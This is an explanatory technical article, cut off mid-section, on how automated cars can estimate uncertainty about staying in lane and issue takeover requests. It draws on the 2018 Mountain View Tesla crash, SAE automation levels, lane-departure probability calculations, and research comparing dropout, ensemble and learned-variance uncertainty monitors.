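# Requests to Intervene When an Automated Car Is Unsure Its Planned Path Stays in Lane

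## What a request to intervene is, and why a car should report its own uncertainty

A request to intervene is an alert in which an automated driving system asks a human to take over the driving. United Nations rules call it a transition demand, and much of the research literature calls it a takeover request. A system may issue one because a radar has failed or because emergency crews are diverting traffic ahead. A less obvious reason is that the system has too little evidence to support its planned path, meaning the positions it plans for the car over the next few seconds, and following that path may take the car out of its lane. In that case nothing has broken, and the system still produces a path. The difficulty is detecting that the path is poor early enough for a person to act.

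On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X followed a path out of its lane and crashed in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The car was heading south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, controlling speed and steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's log. At the crash site, an exit lane splits off to the left, and two painted lines open into a gore, a long paved triangle that no vehicle should enter. The gore's right-hand line, which also marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had worn faint, and the left-hand line was easier to see. About 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. Two seconds later the car was roughly centred between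 the gore's lines, as it would have been in a lane, and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the crash cushion at the end of the gore at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The system had not alerted the driver that the car was leaving its lane, and the driver, most likely distracted by a phone game, neither braked nor steered.

### What a request means at Levels 2, 3 and 4

How important an alert is depends on who is responsible for the driving when it sounds. *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels, three of which matter for lane departures.

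At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and corrects it. Autopilot in 2018 was a Level 2 system. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a new Mercedes system that is also Level 2, although it can drive through a city from starting point to destination. An alert at this level helps the driver but transfers no responsibility, because the driver is already responsible. SAE International does not count a brief lapse caused by a Level 2 system's design limits as a system failure, and the driver is responsible for catching it.

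At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as dense motorway traffic, and the human may look away but must respond to a request. SAE International calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a fire alarm without watching it. In the standard's strict sense, only a Level 3 system issues a "request to intervene", and it should be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Such cars are still uncommon. China gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025 (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). Volkswagen's Chinese arm has only recently begun testing in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

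A Level 4 car may prompt someone on board to drive, but it must be able to reach a safe stop on its own if nobody does. An estimate of its own uncertainty is still useful because it can trigger this fallback.

The levels also specify who monitors the system's performance, which is the driver at Level 2 and the system itself from Level 3 upwards. SAE International gives an example close to the Mountain View case, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead. If they stay obscured for longer, it issues a request to intervene. The example does not include a method for deciding how long the lines can stay obscured, or how poor the substitutes can become, before the feature should issue the request.

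### From camera to steering wheel

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) summarises the two main ways engineers build the software that turns camera images into steering. In a modular system, a perception module finds lane lines, vehicles and other objects in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where the moving objects will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns that path into steering angles and other commands. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these modules with one neural network trained on recordings of human driving. DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network used in much of the research on lane-keeping failures, takes in a camera image and outputs a steering command. Other end-to-end networks output a planned path, which a conventional controller then follows.

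The choice between a modular and an end-to-end design affects where engineers can measure uncertainty. In a modular car, they can attach an estimate to the detected lane line and trace its effect on the path. DAVE-2 has no explicit lane line or path, so the estimate has to come from the network's internal state, the spread of its outputs or the image itself.

In either design, a path can be judged only against a target lane, the lane the car should be in. On an ordinary stretch of road, that is the current lane. During a lane change, it is the destination lane, so crossing the old lane line is part of the plan, but overshooting the new lane is a departure. At a fork, it is the branch the route follows. The Mountain View driver was continuing on Highway 101, so the target lane was the second from the left, and the gore and the exit lane were both outside it.

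The fork also shows why a car cannot check its position using only the lines it has detected. Cross-track error is the sideways distance between the car and a reference line such as the lane centre. The Tesla's cross-track error was close to zero when measured from the middle of the gore, but large and growing when measured from the middle of the target lane. A controller that checks only how well the car follows its planned path will not detect such an error.

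### The argument for reporting uncertainty

A driving network returns an answer for every image. To train DAVE-2, Grewal and colleagues adjusted the network's weights to minimise the average squared difference between its steering angles and those of a human expert. This procedure does not include an option to give no answer, so the trained network returns a steering angle even for an image of a snowstorm or a kitchen.

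A car will encounter some images that lie outside what its network has learned. Grewal and colleagues analysed recordings that include simulated laps at night and in rain, fog and snow, driven by networks trained only on sunny scenes. These laps and the runs by deliberately defective networks contain 265 failures in total. A network's apparent confidence does not reliably warn of such problems, because neural networks are known for predictions that are both wrong and overconfident.

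The driver cannot see how sure the car is of its path, because the wheel can turn just as smoothly when the path is baseless as when it is well founded. The look of the road is also a poor guide, because different scenes are hard for people and for neural networks. When NTSB investigators drove through the Mountain View site at the same time of day as the crash, the low sun caused only minor glare and they could readily see the lines around the gore. On two of the driver's earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had pulled left in what appears to be the same place, and each time the driver steered back within two seconds. After the second, the driver texted a friend about the near miss. Knowing in general that the system was unreliable at that fork did not help on the morning of the crash, when the driver was looking elsewhere.

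So the signal has to come from the system, which has the information needed to produce it. Restricting the system to the conditions it was designed for, as the NTSB pressed Tesla to do with Autopilot, works for conditions someone can list beforehand, such as roads with cross traffic. But worn paint can begin and end within a few hundred metres, and SAE International leaves it to the automated system to determine, as it drives, when such a change calls for a fallback. Applying the restriction then also requires an uncertainty estimate. Tesla moved some way in this direction in June 2018 with an update that alerts a driver whose hands are off the wheel as soon as the system detects unusual lane lines, or finds no valid lane and no vehicle to follow. The NTSB could not say whether the update would have prevented the crash.

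The argument for having a car report its own uncertainty holds only if the uncertainty score is higher when the car is more likely to fail, and the human can respond in the time that remains.

The evidence from the Mountain View crash leaves open whether Autosteer was uncertain about the lane line. Tesla's engineers surmised that Autosteer had momentarily lost its prediction of the line, had picked out a stronger line on the left of the gore, or both. If it lost the prediction, a monitor (a component that scores the system's uncertainty) could have detected the problem. If it locked on to a clear but wrong line, its uncertainty about that line may have stayed low. The vehicle ahead might still have revealed the error, since a dashcam in an oncoming car showed that vehicle staying in the proper lane.

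The second condition conflicts with the first, because failures are easier to predict the closer they are. The best monitor that Grewal and colleagues tested used the disagreement among fifty networks as its score. It caught every failure when looking one second ahead and 84% when looking three seconds ahead. Their simulated car was travelling at 30 mph, and earlier simulator work had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed. A driver who has been watching a film on a motorway may well need more time. 蔺 reports that China's new safety standard, due to take effect in July 2027, accordingly requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

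### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. A network trained without examples of snow has high epistemic uncertainty on a snowy road. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation. A system can measure it, but more training data does not remove it.

If *x* is the camera image, *y* the car's sideways position two seconds from now and *w* one of the many sets of network weights that fit the training data, the total variance splits into two parts:

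$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)]+\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w])$$

The first term is the spread each model predicts, averaged over the models, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much the models' best estimates differ, and represents epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty arises at a fork if half the drivers in the training data went left, half went straight on, and the network is not given the route. The single answer that minimises squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the gore. A million more recordings would not change that average, but giving the network the route would, so what counts as irreducible depends on the inputs the designer supplies. The Mountain View crash looks more like a gap in learning, because people could see the lines, although the investigators could not determine how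 far the sun had affected the camera. The distinction hardly matters to the driver, because either kind of uncertainty can put the car over the line, but an engineer can reduce a gap in learning by collecting more data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better sensor, a map or a request to intervene.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor's score triggers a request when it passes a threshold. Each stretch of driving then falls into one of four categories. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 ten-second stretches.

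| | Car would have left the lane | Car would have stayed in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| **Timely request** | 16 hits | 64 false alarms |
| **No timely request** | 4 misses | 9,916 correct silences |

A request that comes too late to help counts as a miss. The column headings include "would have" because once a driver takes over, nobody can observe what the car would have done. The table is therefore much easier to fill in from a simulator than from the road.

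Recall is the share of departures that the monitor caught, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of requests that were warranted, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

Two further measures describe a monitor across all thresholds. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen departure has a higher score than a randomly chosen uneventful stretch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each departure when stretches are ranked from highest score to lowest. Suppose a monitor ranks ten stretches and the three departures come first, third and sixth. The precision values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.72. Of the 21 possible pairs of a departure and an uneventful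 stretch, 17 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81.

AUROC and average precision can differ widely when departures are rare. In the table, the monitor raises false alarms in only 0.64% of the uneventful stretches, which looks excellent on the ROC curve, yet four in five of its requests are unwarranted. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on these data but an average precision of only about 0.002, the share of stretches that end in a departure. A monitor can therefore have an AUROC close to 1 even when most of its requests are unwarranted, so a published AUROC is of little use for judging this without the average precision, or the precision and recall at a stated threshold.

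## Turning "the path may leave the lane" into a probability

Counting hits and misses requires an exact definition of a lane departure. Let *e(t)* be the car's cross-track error at time *t*, measured from the centre of the target lane, positive to the right and negative to the left. The lane margin *m* is how far a centred car can drift before its side reaches the line:

$$m=\frac{W_{\text{lane}}-W_{\text{car}}}{2}$$

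Over a planning horizon of *T* seconds, a departure occurs if the error exceeds the margin in either direction at any moment:

$$P(\text{departure})=P\Big(\max_{0\le t\le T}|e(t)|>m\Big)$$

*e(t)* describes where the car will actually be, which may differ from its planned position. A path that follows the centre of the lane exactly on the car's internal map can still have a high probability of departure, because the map may be half a metre off. The probability assumes that no human takes over.

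At the start of a lane change, the car is a whole lane width from the centre of its target lane, so the formula would immediately indicate a departure. Until the car is fully inside that lane, only crossing the far line should count as a departure.

### A worked example

Take a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.9 m wide. The margin is (3.5 − 1.9)/2 = 0.8 m. Suppose that the error three seconds ahead follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.35 m. Each limit is then 0.8/0.35 = 2.286 standard deviations from the mean. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, the chance that the car is outside its lane at that instant is

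$$P(|e|>0.8)=2\,[1-\Phi(2.286)]=2\times 0.0111\approx 2.2\%$$

Now suppose the path is also biased 0.3 m to the right. The car has only 0.5 m left on that side, or 1.43 standard deviations, and 1.1 m on the other, or 3.14 standard deviations:

$$P=[1-\Phi(1.43)]+[1-\Phi(3.14)]=0.0766+0.0008\approx 7.7\%$$

A bias of less than half the margin more than triples the risk without changing the spread, so a monitor that measures only the spread would give the same score with or without the bias.

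The margin is also correct only if the car is parallel to the lane. If a car 4.8 m long points two degrees to one side, its front corner sticks out about 8 cm further. That cuts the margin to 0.72 m and raises the probability from 2.2% to about 4%.

These figures give the probability that the car is outside its lane at one instant. The probability that it leaves the lane at any time within the three-second horizon is at least as high, and it is higher if the car might stray earlier and come back. If the car drifts steadily to one side, any car that is outside at two seconds is still outside at three, so the probability stays at 2.2%. If the error wanders in many small independent steps, the probability doubles to about 4.5%, because an error that has just reached the limit is equally likely to end up on either side of it. For every path that ends outside the lane, there is therefore another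 that reached the limit and ended inside.

Multiplying the chances of staying in lane at each instant gives a far worse answer, because it treats the instants as unrelated. With a 2.2% chance of leaving the lane at each of sixty instants, the total would come to 74%. But a car that is 10 cm off centre now will be roughly 10 cm off centre a twentieth of a second later, so most of the sixty checks add almost no new risk. The practical method is to simulate several thousand error histories and count the share that cross a line at any point.

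The normal distribution is an assumption, and it matters most when the calculated risk is low. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the chance of being outside the lane at a given instant is 0.006%. If one time in a hundred the system has locked on to the wrong line, and its error then has a standard deviation of 2 m, the chance rises about a hundredfold, to 0.7%. An engineer who fits a normal distribution to ordinary driving data could easily miss those cases, which include the kind of error that Tesla's engineers suspected at Mountain View.

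### Where the error comes from

The 0.35 m is a total. The table shows one way to arrive at it, with invented figures for five sources of error.

| Source | Example | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-line detection | Worn paint or glare | 0.20 m | 0.0400 m² |
| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | Weak satellite signal | 0.15 m | 0.0225 m² |
| Map | Lanes repainted since the survey | 0.10 m | 0.0100 m² |
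| Planning | Path cuts a bend | 0.10 m | 0.0100 m² |
| Steering response | Late or weak steering | 0.20 m | 0.0400 m² |
| **Total** | | **0.35 m** | **0.1225 m²** |

If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.75 m, which is correct only if all the errors always push the car in the same direction. Because the sum uses squares, the largest errors dominate it. Halving the map error would cut the total only to 0.34 m, while halving the detection error would cut it to 0.30 m.

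Steering response is easy to overlook because it arises after the system has chosen its path. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), a version of comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, describe a new program that learns, as the car drives, how long the car takes to reach the sideways acceleration that the software has requested. This delay includes processing time and lag in the steering actuator and the car itself, and it differs even between cars of the same model. The software began using the learned values in *openpilot 0.10* (2025).

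A small error in the assumed delay can matter. In a bend that requires 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car that responds a tenth of a second later than expected runs about 0.3 m wide after three seconds if nothing corrects it. Frequent replanning removes much of this error. The rest is a bias, so that car will run wide in every such bend. Across a fleet, these biases look like random spread, so an engineer who pools the fleet's data into one standard deviation will overstate the risk for most cars and understate it for a few.

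The sum also fails when two errors share a cause. Low sun can spoil lane-line detection and, if the car uses its camera to work out its position, localisation as well. For two errors *a* and *b* with correlation *ρ*, the variance has an extra term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a+b)=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$$

If the detection and localisation errors in the table have a correlation of 0.8, the total standard deviation rises from 0.35 m to 0.41 m, and the chance of being outside the lane at that instant rises from 2.2% to 5.3%. A correlation measured in clear weather may be close to zero and so not reveal this increase.

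### Lane-line confidence in openpilot

openpilot's design in 2021 shows how a shared cause can defeat a sensible use of confidence. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, describe it. A neural network produced the left line, the right line, a confidence score for each, and a predicted path based on what the camera had recently seen. The planner took a weighted average of the two lines and the path, with the confidence scores as weights. Where the lines were clear, the car drove midway between them. Where they were faint, it relied more on the predicted path.

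This works when the paint is worn, as long as the rest of the scene still shows where the road goes. Jiao and colleagues tested it against a "dirty road patch", a pattern that looks like ordinary dirt to a driver but misleads the network. The patch was 96 m long and started about 40 m ahead of the car. As the car approached, confidence in both lines fell sharply, and the planner shifted weight to the predicted path. But the patch had also bent the predicted path, so the car moved off centre.

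The confidence scores could warn of a deviation, since they stayed fairly steady on unaltered road and fell as the car began to deviate, but they could not be used to predict its size. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 has no equivalent in metres, so it cannot go into the formula for a departure. The researchers therefore had a second network estimate a variance for each point on each line, adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts, and used the total to draw a band around the line. Using these bands to guide the path and limit speed and steering reduced the sideways deviation under attack by 55% to 90% compared with the original software. The researchers expected the method to work for natural disturbances too, but their case study was the deliberate attack.

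Their planner also needed a single confidence score for the pair of lines. For separate scores *l* and *r*, Jiao and colleagues used

$$c=l+r-l\,r$$

If the scores are true probabilities and the two detections fail independently, this is the chance that at least one detection is right. Two scores of 0.6 then give 0.84. If the detections always fail together, for example because glare hides both lines, the chance is only 0.6.

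comma.ai has since taken the lines out of the steering altogether. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the company began shipping driving models that did not refer to lane lines in 2021. Later, as the notes for *openpilot 0.9.7* explain, the network began to output the curvature the car should follow, in place of a path that other software had to turn into steering. The network in version 0.11 still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only for display. Low lane-line confidence therefore no longer changes the path. A monitor could still read it as a sign of a difficult scene, but engineers would have to measure afresh how well it predicts departures, because the 2021 results came from a car that steered by those lines.

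### From steering angle to sideways error

When a network outputs a steering command, the easiest uncertainty to measure is the spread of that command, for example across several separately trained copies of the network. The same spread can be harmless in one situation and serious in another, so a wide spread does not necessarily mean a high probability of leaving the lane.

Speed is one reason. Suppose the steering wheel is one degree off for three seconds, in a car whose wheelbase is 2.8 m and whose front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees of steering wheel. Ignoring tyre slip, the sideways error is about

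$$y\approx\frac{\delta\,(vt)^2}{2L}$$

where *δ* is the error at the front wheels in radians, *v* the speed, *t* the time and *L* the wheelbase. At 36 km/h the car ends up 0.19 m off, well within the 0.8 m margin. At 108 km/h it ends up 1.7 m off and has left the lane.

The car's position also depends on how long each error lasts. The 1.7 m figure assumes that the error stays the same for three seconds. If the command instead has an independent error every tenth of a second, with a standard deviation of one degree, the errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the car's position is about 0.35 m. The spread of the command at a single moment is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

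The spread also doesn't show where the car is in the lane. A car already 0.6 m off centre has much less room for error than one in the middle. If every copy of the network has learned the same mistake, the spread may be small even when their commands would steer the car into a gore.

To get a probability, the system has to convert its uncertainty about steering into uncertainty about the car's path. It can draw many possible sequences of steering commands, run each through a model of the car's motion, and count how many of the resulting paths cross a lane line. This takes more computing time, and it still misses errors that all the networks share.

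### When the target lane is in doubt

At a fork, the average of two good paths is a bad path. Suppose the centres of the two branches are 4 m apart three seconds ahead, and the network gives each branch a 50% chance. The mean path is 2 m from either centre, so with a margin of 0.8 m it is outside both lanes. A bell curve fitted to the network's prediction would peak at this mean path, which no driver would take.

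The network therefore has to keep the alternatives separate and give each its own probability, and the planner has to choose one. The probability of departure then depends on whether the chosen branch is the right one:

$$P(\text{departure})=\sum_k P(\text{target lane is }k)\;P(\text{departure}\mid k)$$

If the system is 99% sure it has chosen the right branch, and the chance of straying from that branch is 2.2%, the total risk is about 3.2%. Almost a third of that comes from the choice of branch. If the car has no route and the two branches are equally likely, the total is about 51%, and better steering can't bring it below 50%. If the car knows its route, a 50% split in the network's prediction need not mean this much risk.

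The same formula applies when markings are missing or contradictory. In roadworks, the old lines may still be visible beside temporary ones. Suppose that the system follows the old lines, that there is a 20% chance that the valid lane lies 1 m to the left, and that the spread is again 0.35 m. If the lane has shifted, the probability that the car is outside it is about 72%. The total probability is 0.8 × 2.2% + 0.2 × 72%, or about 16%. The detector may locate both sets of lines with high confidence, so that confidence would not reveal this risk.

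Where there are no usable lines, some planners look for ground that the car can drive on. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, argue that current end-to-end planners treat what they perceive as fully reliable. Their system draws a map of the scene from above and estimates, for each point, the probability *p* that it is drivable. It then pulls uncertain points towards a neutral score of 0.5:

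$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H$$

*H* is the entropy of *p*, a measure of doubt that runs from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when *p* is 0.5. A point with a 90% chance of being drivable scores only 0.71. The system gives each candidate path the score of its worst point, which fits the definition of a departure as needing only one bad moment.

A drivable surface may lie outside the target lane, as the paved gore at Mountain View did. Ryu and colleagues observed that planners often drift towards the edge of the lane even where they predict with high confidence that the ground is drivable. They therefore added a training penalty for straying from the lane centre. It applies only where the human driver in the training data was following the lane, so the car can still turn or change lanes. The system did well on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving scenes. The system's score *S* is useful for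 ranking paths, but it is not a probability of leaving the lane, and a threshold on it would need separate testing.

### Uncertainty about the consequence

Confidence in a line and spread in a steering angle both measure uncertainty about a prediction, but a monitor needs a measure of uncertainty about whether the car will stay in its lane. A system may be unsure whether the car will be 60 m or 70 m down a straight road in three seconds, but that large uncertainty has no effect on lane keeping. The risk from a given sideways spread also depends on lane width. A spread of 0.35 m gives a 2.2% chance of being outside a 3.5 m lane, but about a 12% chance of being outside a 3.0 m lane.

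*CARPAL* (Huang, McGill and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this distinction matters. Its system monitors a human driver, predicts the driver's path over the next three seconds, and can override the steering to avoid a near collision. The researchers wanted it to take control only when there were good grounds to.

For comparison, they built a monitor that estimated how far the predicted path would be from the real one. It intervened only if the estimated error was small and the predicted path passed within 1.6 m of an obstacle. This rule fails when a driver heading for a parked car might take any of several paths, all of them too close to it. The estimated error is then large, so the monitor does not intervene.

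CARPAL estimates the utility of an outcome, meaning how good it will be. A position scores higher if it is farther from the nearest obstacle and, with a smaller weight, if the driver is more likely to want to be there. The distance part of the score levels off, so extra distance hardly counts once a position is far from obstacles. During training, the software scores ten samples of the driver's predicted path and ten backup paths from a planner. The network learns to estimate the mean and variance of each set's scores directly from the camera image and the car's motion. If the backup paths have the higher mean, the system takes control when both variances are low and only warns the driver when either is high.

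The data came from 30 hours of city driving by a safety driver and contained no dangerous situations, so Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the test examples. They either stretched the driver's path by 20%, so that it sometimes hit an obstacle, or inserted obstacles into the image. CARPAL caught more of the cases that needed intervention than the accuracy-based monitor did, with fewer false alarms. Even a simple rule that assumed constant velocity did better than that monitor. Giving the monitor the true values of the quantity it estimated, calculated afterwards from the recordings, made it slightly worse, so its main problem was the choice of quantity.

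The size of the benefit on the road is unknown. The researchers report a 35.6% improvement in risky scenes, measured on their own utility scale. They tested on recordings, in which neither the driver nor the traffic could react. Lane keeping would also need a different score. CARPAL averages utility along the path, so many safe moments could outweigh one moment over the line. Using the smallest margin along the path as the score would better match the definition of a departure.

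The roles are also reversed in CARPAL, where the human drives and the car determines whether to override, so high uncertainty is a reason for the car not to override. When the car is driving, doing nothing means continuing along the doubtful path. A monitor that used CARPAL's rule unchanged would act only when it predicted danger with high confidence, but a request to intervene is also needed when the system cannot determine whether there is danger.

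## Measuring uncertainty inside the driving network

To calculate the chance of a lane departure, an engineer needs the spread of the car's possible positions, but a network such as DAVE-2 outputs only a single steering angle. Three common ways to get a spread are to train the network to output a variance as well as an angle, to run one network many times with random parts switched off, and to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

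### A network that outputs its own variance

The engineer gives the network a second output, so that for an image *x* it produces a steering angle *μ(x)* and a variance *σ²(x)*. The training recordings contain the angle *y* that a human driver chose but no correct variance, so the network has to learn the variance from the size of its own errors. The usual training loss is

$$L=\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2(x)$$

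A larger variance reduces the first term, the penalty for a wrong angle, but increases the second. Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when *σ²* equals the average squared error. If drivers' angles vary by about half a degree on a clear straight road and by three degrees on a worn bend, the network learns to output variances of about 0.25 and 9 square degrees.

The predicted variance is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It adds almost no computation, because the network still processes each image once. However, the same network produces both the variance and the steering angle. If its training data contained no snow, it had no errors on snow to learn from, so its variance for a snowy road is as unreliable as its steering angle.

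Ryu and colleagues used a learned variance in their drivability map. For each point on the map, their network outputs a mean score and a standard deviation for every class of ground. The system draws random scores from these distributions, converts each draw into probabilities and averages them. On the hardest NAVSIM scenes, the overall score out of 100 was 59.7 without the map, 66.6 with the map but no variance, and 69.2 with both, so most of the gain came from the map itself. They modelled only aleatoric uncertainty and left the model's own uncertainty to future work.

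### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on while the car drives. The system copies each camera image *T* times, runs each copy through the network with a different random set of units switched off, and collects *T* steering angles. It steers by their mean and uses their variance as the uncertainty score:

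$$\bar{y}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t \qquad s^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2}-\bar{y}^2$$

The full formula adds the same constant to every image's score to account for noise in the data, so this doesn't change which images score highest.

The variance mainly measures epistemic uncertainty. Training pushes the thinned-out versions of the network towards the same answer on familiar images, but not on unfamiliar ones. The method needs only one training run and one set of weights in memory, but it has to run the network repeatedly on every image, often 32 to 128 times. A network without dropout layers needs them added before training.

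### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, the engineer trains *N* networks separately, usually with the same design and data but different random starting weights and a different image order. Every network then processes every frame. The formulas for the mean and variance are the same as for dropout, with networks in place of passes.

If each network also outputs its own variance, the system can add the two kinds of uncertainty:

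$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma_n^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\mu_n-\bar{\mu})^2$$

This is the earlier split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, estimated from *N* networks.

| Method | Kind of uncertainty | Training cost | Running cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned variance** | Aleatoric | One network | One pass |
| **Monte Carlo dropout** | Mainly epistemic | One network | *T* passes, one set of weights in memory |
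| **Deep ensemble** | Epistemic, plus aleatoric if each network outputs a variance | *N* networks | *N* passes, *N* sets of weights in memory |

### One frame, five predictions

Suppose five networks look at a frame with faded lane lines and output steering-wheel angles of −1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 degrees, where positive means right. The mean is 1.0 degree. The differences from the mean are −2.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 2.0, so the variance is

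$$s^2=\frac{4+0.25+0+0.25+4}{5}=1.7$$

and the standard deviation is 1.30 degrees. If the networks' own variances average 0.5, the total variance is 2.2, and disagreement between the networks accounts for 77% of it.

On a clearer frame, the same networks output 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 degrees. The mean is again 1.0, so the car steers as before, but the standard deviation is only 0.14 degrees. With the same car and speed as earlier (108 km/h), a steering error of one standard deviation lasting three seconds would put the car 2.2 m off its path for the first frame and 0.24 m off for the second. Only the first error would take the car out of a lane with a 0.8 m margin.

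Five predictions give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate is about 70% of the true variance with five predictions and about 20% with fifty. A small ensemble's score will therefore jump from frame to frame even when the scene hardly changes.

### Early warnings in simulation

One of the first tests of these scores as warnings was by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. They added dropout to two versions of PilotNet, the later name for DAVE-2, and ran 128 passes per image in the Udacity simulator, a simple driving simulator, at about 15 mph. The first version output a steering angle. The second chose among 200 classes, each covering a quarter of a degree, which allowed the researchers to calculate the mutual information:

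$$I=H\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Here *p_t* is the set of class probabilities from pass *t*, and *H* is its entropy. Suppose there are only two classes, left and right. If one pass gives left 90% and another gives right 90%, their average is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both passes give 50:50, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information therefore measures how much the passes differ and excludes any uncertainty they share.

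The researchers labelled 200 images by hand, marking an image "unsafe" if a straight line at the predicted angle, representing about three seconds of travel, ended off the road. The variance of the first network's predicted angle was a poor guide to which images were unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.64. The second network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.77. A mutual information threshold of 0.612 flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones. The simulator sent six images a second, so a monitor that alerted on any single flagged image would have raised one or two false alarms per second of safe driving.

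Mutual information also passed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before each of the first five recorded crashes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score that flags more than a quarter of safe images will often pass its threshold by chance within a few seconds.

A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019), turned the score into a staged response. It used Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Drawing a value for every weight gives one complete network, and repeated draws give many. The certainty of a decision is the probability that a network drawn this way would steer within a set number of degrees of the car's chosen angle. If the certainty is below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the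 operator. If it is below 0.6, the car brakes and asks the operator to take control. With an allowed difference of half a degree, three of the five predictions for the faded frame agree with the mean, so the certainty is 0.6. This triggers the milder response, and any lower value would trigger the severe one.

Five draws are too few for such a fine distinction. The researchers give a formula for the number of draws *n* that keeps the error below *θ*, except with probability *γ*:

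$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this comes to 738 draws, far more than most of the driving monitors described here use.

In the CARLA driving simulator, one network always hit a stationary car 40 m ahead when conditions were unfamiliar. With the warnings switched on, it avoided the car in about 90% of runs, and in familiar conditions it never stopped to request help. In another test, on a roundabout, a network that used dropout drove perfectly in the weather it had trained in but failed badly in rain. The test measured how well the network drove, so it does not show whether the dropout score would have given a warning.

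*Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* (Kumari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to steering alone. Its Bayesian network learned to steer from laser distance readings on one track in TORCS, a racing simulator, and then drove on others. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted steering divided by the mean. When the score stayed outside ±3 for a tenth of a second (50 steps of two milliseconds), a person took over the steering. The network resumed control once the score had stayed within ±3 for the same length of time. On one twisty track, the person took over at only one place, a hairpin.

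Dividing by the mean inflates the ratio on straight roads, where the mean steering angle is close to zero. In the faded frame, the ratio is 1.3. If all five predictions were shifted 0.9 degrees to the left, the networks would disagree by the same amount, but the mean would fall to 0.1 and the ratio would rise to 13. Kumari and colleagues did not report how many failures their rule caught or how many false alarms it raised.

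### Ensembles against dropout on 265 failures

Grewal and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, training DAVE-2 networks on more than 32,000 sunny images from the Udacity simulator. They counted a failure whenever the car left the track. The 265 failures come from three sets of test drives: 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night; 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow; and sunny drives by the deliberately faulty networks. The researchers set the threshold for each uncertainty score from normal sunny driving and checked whether the score passed it one, two and three seconds before each failure.

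They summarised the results with F3, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives much more weight to recall:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

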